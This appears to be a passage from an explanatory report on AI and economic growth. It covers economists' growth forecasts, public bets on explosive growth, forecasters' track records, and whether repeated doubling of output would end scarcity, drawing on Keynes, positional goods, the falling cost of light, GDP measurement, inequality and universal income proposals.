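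These answers are surprisingly low, because the rapid scenario comes close to meeting the condition under which most models predict very fast growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18% when machines can do everything. Economists who expect 3.5% must believe that something will prevent capable AI, for decades, from doing most of the economy's work. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned the long delay between earlier technologies and their productivity gains. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the time needed to build power stations and data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some thought a rich country could not sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs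 before 2030.

The method may also have kept the forecasts low. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and they accept that this may have pulled answers towards the historical average. By contrast, the Anthropic Institute's survey, which did not ask the public to forecast growth directly, implied growth of 5.3%. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) finished the eight-hour questionnaire, and they may differ from those who did not.

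### What the forecasters disagree about

Karger and colleagues also measured why the economists' forecasts varied. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth under the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. They concluded that economists disagree far more about the economic effects of AI than about how capable it will become.

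Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. Both conclusions can be right because they are about different groups of forecasters. The published forecasts assume very different amounts of automation. Most economists in the survey thought that even rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so if one gave the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gave it 25%, their growth forecasts could still differ by only 0.2 points. Some economists may also have imagined more advanced AI than others did when they read the same scenario, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics.

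In a later survey, in February 2026, the institute's regular panel gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the main study's respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the institute reported in October that roughly four in five people in every group expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

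Other surveys of economists use vaguer questions. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked prominent American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity, but they were unsure by how much. Acemoglu pointed to "huge uncertainty" and the time that complex organisations need to adopt new tools. Chad Syverson, who helped develop the idea of the productivity J-curve, expected substantial gains that would probably not show up in the statistics at first. Pete Klenow of Stanford wrote that stock prices seemed to reflect an expectation of substantially higher growth.

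*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes an October 2026 Financial Times poll of 94 economists, in which 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. "Significantly" could mean half a percentage point of growth or five, so these answers reveal little about how much growth the economists expected. Chow and colleagues cite a more specific 2023 survey of European economists, in which 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to 4-6% a year over the next decade, though many commented that they expected a smaller rise.

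Forecasters who publish yearly figures expect growth to change very little. The 32 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) predicted growth of 2.1-2.4% each year from 2026 to 2029. The big Wall Street banks expect growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to 1.9-2.5% in 2027 because they think AI investment will rise more slowly. The macroeconomists in the survey reported by Econbrowser named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, though most do not expect one soon.

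The economist Gad Levanon is more optimistic and expects average growth of 3-4% a year through 2031 if the country avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

### Bets on explosive growth

Unlike survey respondents, bettors lose money if they are wrong. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll agreed to a bet on whether American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000. At these 4:1 odds, those betting on fast growth break even on average if it has a 20% chance of happening.

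The optimists win as soon as real GDP per person in any quarter is 15% or more above its highest level across all quarters at least a year earlier. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, this rule excludes recoveries from a slump. The terms count only humans as people, in case statistical agencies ever include AI systems in the population. The optimists would win under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which the economy grows by about 16.6% in the year to the start of 2030.

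By November, according to EconoTimes, Dwarkesh Patel had joined the bet on the side of fast growth and Robin Hanson had joined against it, and Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Hanson proposed the theory that the world economy grows in sudden jumps, but someone can believe that another jump is coming and still doubt that it will arrive by 2033.

Earlier bets set higher thresholds or later deadlines. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who expects AI to replace most human labour, made two in 2023 against the economist Bryan Caplan and Ted Sanders, who thought fast growth very unlikely. Caplan describes them in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan also has a "feast-or-famine" bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and gives its terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

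| Bettors (optimist first) | What the optimist needs | Deadline | Optimist loses or wins | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 or $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | GWP or world energy use above 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 or $4,000 in shares | 20% |
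| Barnett against Caplan | GWP above 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500 or $2,000 in shares | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | GWP at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half | End of 2044 | $1,000 or $5,000 | 17% |

Karnofsky would also win if a catastrophe halved world output, so his odds do not measure belief in growth alone. To quadruple by 2044, the world economy would have to grow by 7.2% a year on average, about twice its usual rate.

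Caplan's main argument is that political obstacles will prevent explosive growth. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when a firm can wait ten years for building permits. His bet with Barnett requires a rise of only 30%, which is much easier to reach, although permits would still be an obstacle.

### What the odds reveal

Betting odds can understate how likely an optimist thinks fast growth is. An optimist who wins will probably live in a much richer world, where an extra dollar matters less. If a dollar there is worth half as much to the winner as in an ordinary world, a bet on fast growth at 4:1 odds breaks even when fast growth has a 33% chance. If a dollar is worth a fifth as much, the break-even chance is 56%. In that second case, someone who thinks fast growth slightly more likely than not could reasonably refuse the bet.

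The same reasoning applies to the doubters. They pay only if fast growth happens, and losing money hurts less in a richer world, so a doubter could accept 4:1 odds while thinking fast growth has a 25% or 30% chance. The odds are therefore terms both sides could accept, not either side's actual estimate of the probability. Sanders thinks fast growth is very unlikely, yet his bet has the same odds as Moll's.

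Barnett's bets partly address this problem by measuring the stakes in American shares bought in July 2023. Caplan explains that a fixed $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. If an AI boom multiplied share prices, the prize would grow too, though Chow and colleagues' work suggests that a boom need not raise share prices. The 2026 bet adjusts its stakes only for inflation, but the problem is smaller because the bet pays out when the first fast year appears, when the economy might be only 15% or 20% larger than before. The winner would even value the winnings more if they had lost income, as office workers do in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

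Odds that people state without betting vary more widely. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy at 10-20%. Both assumed that AI did the vast majority of human tasks, so their odds for any particular date would be lower. A few small bets between people who know each other are weak evidence of what everyone else believes, but they are more useful as a record, because their terms are precise enough to show later who was right.

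### How accurate the forecasters have been

Growth forecasts from technology leaders have so far been much too high. In December 2025 Musk wrote that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months". Twelve months have now passed, and output grew by 2.3% in the four quarters to September 2026. Growth would have to more than quadruple by June 2027 to meet his forecast. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could raise American growth to 4% in 2027, and maybe higher (The News International, *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast*, 2026). Four percent is less than half the rate he had predicted nine months earlier.

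Official forecasts were much closer, but probably too low. In December 2025 the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected the economy to grow by 2.3% during 2026. If the last quarter matches the 2.9% estimate that Chinn cites, growth for the year will be about 3%. The median forecast would then have been 0.7 points too low, while Musk's would have been off by at least seven points if it had applied to 2026. The median policymaker now expects 2.4% growth in 2027, and none expects more than 2.9%.

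The record for forecasts of AI itself is almost the reverse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict events in several fields, including AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had thought that the AI advances that then happened would probably not happen in time. Superforecasters had given these advances an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

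In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but were also too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd estimates that the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

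Caplan has also been too sceptical about AI before. When he made his growth bet with Barnett in 2023, he expected to lose their earlier bet about AI's abilities.

This record is a good reason to put the odds of rapid AI progress above the economists' 14%. But based on their own answers, raising the odds to 50% and keeping everything else the same would lift their average growth forecast for 2025–29 only from about 2.5% to 2.8%. To forecast much higher growth, they would have to change their minds about how very capable AI affects an economy.

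Nobody has a track record on that question yet. In 2025 and 2026, AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected, while GDP grew at close to its usual rate. That mildly supports the economists' view that better AI does not quickly produce faster growth. But firms were using AI for only about 1.4% of paid work in mid-2026, so these two years are weak evidence of what would happen if AI did half of all work.

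## Whether repeated doubling of output would end scarcity

Scarcity may not end even if output doubles as fast as some people predict, because post-scarcity depends on what things cost and who can get them. Some people use the term to mean only that everyone has enough food, shelter and medical care. More often it means that everyone can have the ordinary goods and services they want at little or no cost. Musk goes further and expects machines to supply more than anyone could consume.

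Some scarcity has little to do with growth. The United States already produces about $90,000 per person a year, easily enough to feed and house everyone, yet some Americans go hungry or sleep on the street. Growth still matters a great deal for the world as a whole, where output per person is about $14,000 a year and would have to double almost three times to reach the American level.

### Keynes's forecast

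The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known prediction that scarcity would end. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, he forecast that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. The struggle to make a living would then be over, or nearly over, as long as there was no major war or large rise in population. He suggested a fifteen-hour week, mainly because he thought most people would be unhappy without any work.

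Keynes's 1930 forecast of output was accurate, despite the Second World War and a quadrupling of the world's population. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculated that American output per person was on course for an eightfold rise by 2029. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so the United States has already had almost as much growth as Keynes thought would solve the economic problem.

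Keynes's forecast of working hours failed. British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931 and 35 in 2011, averaged over the whole year. The American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to 39 in 1970 and has hardly changed since. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* describes similar mistaken forecasts by the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller.

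Friedman blames inequality for keeping working hours longer than Keynes expected, because most families never received the income that Keynes thought they would trade for free time. The income of the typical American family grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012, and the working week stopped shrinking around 1973. The financial crisis made the 2012 figure unusually low, but growth was also slow, at 0.6% a year, between 1973 and 2007.

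Inequality can't be the whole explanation, because it rose in most rich countries, yet hours kept falling in some of them. Between 1985 and 2016, average hours per worker fell by 18% in Japan and 16% in Germany but only 3% in the United States, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Part of the fall in Japan and Germany came from the spread of part-time jobs.

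People also took much of their free time in retirement. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect 169,000 hours of leisure and housework over the rest of his life, compared with 268,000 in 2011, a rise of 58%. More than two-thirds of the increase comes in retirement. A long retirement is expensive, which gives people a reason to keep working full weeks before it.

Keynes based his forecast on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting such needs puts them above other people. He thought growth could satisfy absolute needs fairly soon, but that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable".

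Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs is useful, but he treated absolute needs as a fixed list. Nobody in 1930 could buy an antibiotic or a heart transplant, and a patient who needs one today doesn't want it in order to feel superior to others. Invention keeps adding to the things that people would suffer without. If an AI system discovered a cure for a disease, the cure would become a new absolute need, and it would be scarce until everyone could get it.

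### Land, status and human attention

Some things, such as good locations, would stay scarce after any number of doublings because machines cannot make more of them. Suppose 1,000 families want one of the 100 houses that overlook a bay. If every family's income doubles, the houses cost about twice as much, and 900 families still do not get one.

In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on a person's position relative to others, such as a place at the most admired university or the top job in a company. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

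Experiments suggest that the desire for exclusive things goes beyond showing off. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a study in which people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone.

In a second experiment, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas thinks buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy exists. He expects people to spend a growing share of their income on things that other people make or do, including art, teaching, nursing and hospitality. Starbucks, for example, has recently hired more baristas per shop after deciding that its earlier move towards automation was a mistake.

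In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Middle Ages, yet societies that have since become hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on performers as a share of income. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist around 1400 who knows only horses, yoghurt and tents, and who might conclude that once machines made these things plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. Trammell expects the same to happen with AI, although he thinks it could go either way.

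Human time will stay limited however fast the economy grows. An hour of one person's undivided attention takes an hour of that person's time. A lawyer who earns ten times as much as a cleaner can buy ten hours of cleaning with one hour of work, but if everyone earned the same, an hour of work would buy only an hour of cleaning. Robots could clean the lawyer's house without taking up either person's time, but people who want a human nurse or tutor to themselves can't all have one for most of the day. The limit is less strict for singers and teachers, who can reach many people at once.

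Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds energy, minerals and computing equipment to the list of things that may stay scarce. Unlike a sea view, firms can produce or find more of these, so they stay scarce only if demand grows as fast as supply. Computing is a current example. Patel points out that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though there were many more chips and newer ones worked better. Better AI models had given people more valuable uses for the same chip.

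### How GDP can miss abundance

The history of artificial light shows that scarcity can end for one good without GDP doubling quickly. In the 1990s William Nordhaus measured the cost of light through history by calculating how long people at different times had to work for the same amount of it. He burned 9 kilograms of wood, lit a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil, and recorded the brightness with a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

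The table uses his estimates for 1,000 lumen-hours, as quoted by the website Human Progress. A lumen-hour is a unit of light, and a modern bulb gives off 1,000 of them in 54 minutes.

| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Prehistory, with a wood fire | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

Between 1800 and 1992, the cost of light in working time fell about 45,000-fold, halving about every 12 years. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* also shows a large fall in British prices. A million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices.

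Official statistics missed most of this fall because they followed the prices of candles, fuel and lamps instead of the price of light. Suppose a household spends $20 a year on an oil lamp, then switches to an electric bulb that also costs $20 a year but gives ten times as much light. Statisticians who replace one price with the other record no change in prices and no growth in output. If they measured light, they would find that its price had fallen by 90% and its quantity had risen tenfold.

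Better price measurement would raise estimates of past growth, but the Baumol effect would still limit the gain because light is now a tiny part of household budgets. People have practically all the light they want and still work nearly as much as before, because they spend the savings on other things.

The price of AI may be following a similar pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That means it halved every nine or ten months, roughly 15 times as fast as the price of light did after 1800. The data cover less than two years, so they cannot show how long the fall will last.

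Free goods are a bigger problem for GDP. A $150 visit to a doctor adds $150 to output, but the same advice from a free chatbot adds nothing directly. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, treats free services as barter, in which people exchange their attention and personal data for the services, and values the services at what companies spend to provide them. Counting free content this way would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, up from 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. These estimates include free television, websites and search as well as AI, and they depend on strong assumptions about prices.

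Cost is also a poor measure of how much people value something. To measure that value, researchers ask people how much money they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates that as of July 2026, generative AI gave Americans benefits worth $183 billion a year beyond what they paid for it, up from $116 billion a year earlier. These estimates depend heavily on a few users who value AI highly. In March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but the typical user wanted only $11.40, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?*, the paper behind the tracker.

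The $183 billion equals about 0.6% of American GDP. Economists can't just add it to GDP, because GDP also leaves out the benefit people get from everything else, including clean water and electricity, beyond the price they pay. Even if they did, the figure's rise over the year would add only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. The benefits from AI that GDP misses are so far much too small to bring growth to 10% a year.

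### When output grows and most people gain little

GDP can also rise quickly without helping most people. Suppose nine households earn $50,000 each, and a tenth household, which owns the machines, earns $550,000. If output doubles and the tenth household receives all the gain, average income rises from $100,000 to $200,000, but the other nine households still earn $50,000 each.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, according to figures in Growiec and colleagues. If workers' share of income fell, as it does in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, more of the country's income would go to people for owning machines and less to people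 for working, and work is spread much more evenly than ownership. Some of the owners would also be abroad, so much of the income could leave a country that automated its economy without having its own AI companies.

Even the average household may have to wait to benefit from fast growth, because the economy has to invest so much of its output. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, households save 56% of output and consume 44%. Americans now consume about 80%. If the United States moved abruptly to the model's share, consumption would fall by almost half and, even with output growing 18% a year, would take between three and four years to recover.

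Cheaper goods, by contrast, help people who own no shares. People benefited from cheap light without owning part of an electricity company. The economist Avinash Collis cites an estimate by Nordhaus that consumers received 97% of the gains from innovation in the twentieth century and companies 3%. Competition was probably a major reason, since rivals copied new products and drove down their prices. A few companies now dominate the market for the best AI models, so consumers might receive a smaller share this time. But for now, competition between them is pushing AI prices down very quickly.

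### What a universal high income would need

Musk's answer to the loss of wages is a "universal high income". He has not set an amount, so the table assumes $60,000 a year for every US resident, or $240,000 for a family of four, and shows how much growth that would take, ignoring inflation.

| Doublings of output per person | Output per person | Share of output the payment takes | Years needed at 2% growth | Years needed at 15% growth |
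|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90,000 | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $180,000 | 33% | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | $360,000 | 17% | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | $720,000 | 8% | 105 | 15 |

The payment is impossible today because all American taxes raise only about a quarter of output. After three doublings, it would cost about the same share of output as Social Security and Medicare do now. A universal high income is therefore realistic only if output doubles several times, so Musk's plan depends on his growth forecast.

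The payment would also have to rise with output. If it stayed at $60,000, people living on it would fall further behind with each doubling and be outbid for land and other scarce things. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

The government would also need something other than wages to tax, because a wage tax would raise little if most income came from machines. Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital, including chips and robots. A tax on the use of AI models would help at first, but they expect it to matter less over time, because income would move from the makers of AI software to the owners of the equipment it runs on. Owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move, so a single country would struggle to tax it heavily.

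Taxes that reduce investment would also slow growth. In the earlier example of robots that cost a tenth of a worker's yearly output, the economy grows by 28% a year if people invest 25% of output. If taxes shifted 10% of output from investment to consumption, growth would fall to about 15%. A tax on what owners consume would slow growth less than a tax on what they invest, and Trammell mentions a consumption tax as one way to raise the money.

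If machines did nearly all the work, most people would need income other than wages. Supporters of universal payments argue that they are simple and reach everyone, including people who cannot prove that AI cost them their job. Critics worry that people would stop working. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found better wellbeing and small effects on how much people work, but no country has made such a payment permanent. The trials paid modest amounts for a limited time, so they are poor evidence of what people would do with a high income for life.

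Imas worries more about power. Workers can now earn a living from their labour, whichever party governs. If they lived on a monthly payment, they would depend on whoever controlled it. He sees an advantage in "universal basic capital", which gives each person a share of companies instead of a cheque. The income would rise automatically with the value of the machines, and people would own the shares as property, which is harder for a new government to take away. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

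Patel points out that nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits. A fund that bought shares in today's AI laboratories might miss the robot maker that replaced them. Holding shares in every large company would reduce this risk, but it would not help people in countries with few such companies. No proposal that relies on national taxes solves this problem for poor countries, where ending scarcity would matter most.

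Keynes feared that people would suffer a general "nervous breakdown" if they no longer had to work, because they would lose the purpose that earning a living had given them. The long retirements that Crafts describes are mildly reassuring, since older people report high satisfaction with their free time. But retired people have usually had a working life first, and most of their friends have stopped working too.

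### The best case for abundance

The optimists' strongest argument requires only that medicine, education, energy and housing become much cheaper, because worries about these take up so much of most people's lives. Even a modest income would then buy a life that only rich people can afford now.

Medicine and education are the most promising areas. Making another pill of an existing drug usually costs very little, so much of the expense lies in research and testing. AI could make research far cheaper, although testing drugs on people would still take time. An AI doctor or tutor could also serve one more person for the cost of the computing, at any hour and in any language. Some patients and parents would still want a human being, but many people in poor countries now have no doctor or tutor, and for them the comparison with a human expert hardly matters. The positional part of education would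 not become cheaper, because employers would still want to know who ranked highest even if everyone could learn as much as a graduate of the best university.

Energy is harder because it needs equipment, but solar panels have already become much cheaper, and robots could build and install them. Cheap energy would lower the cost of nearly everything else, but it might not reach everyone. Electric light became almost free in rich countries decades ago, yet some people still have none at night because they cannot afford a connection or live where nobody has built a reliable grid.

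Housing would benefit least, because cheaper construction does not make land cheaper. Driverless cars could make it easier to live further from a city, where plots cost less. But if all other necessities became almost free, families would all have more money to bid for homes in the most popular places. Land prices would rise, and much of the gain would go to landowners unless cities allowed more homes on each plot.
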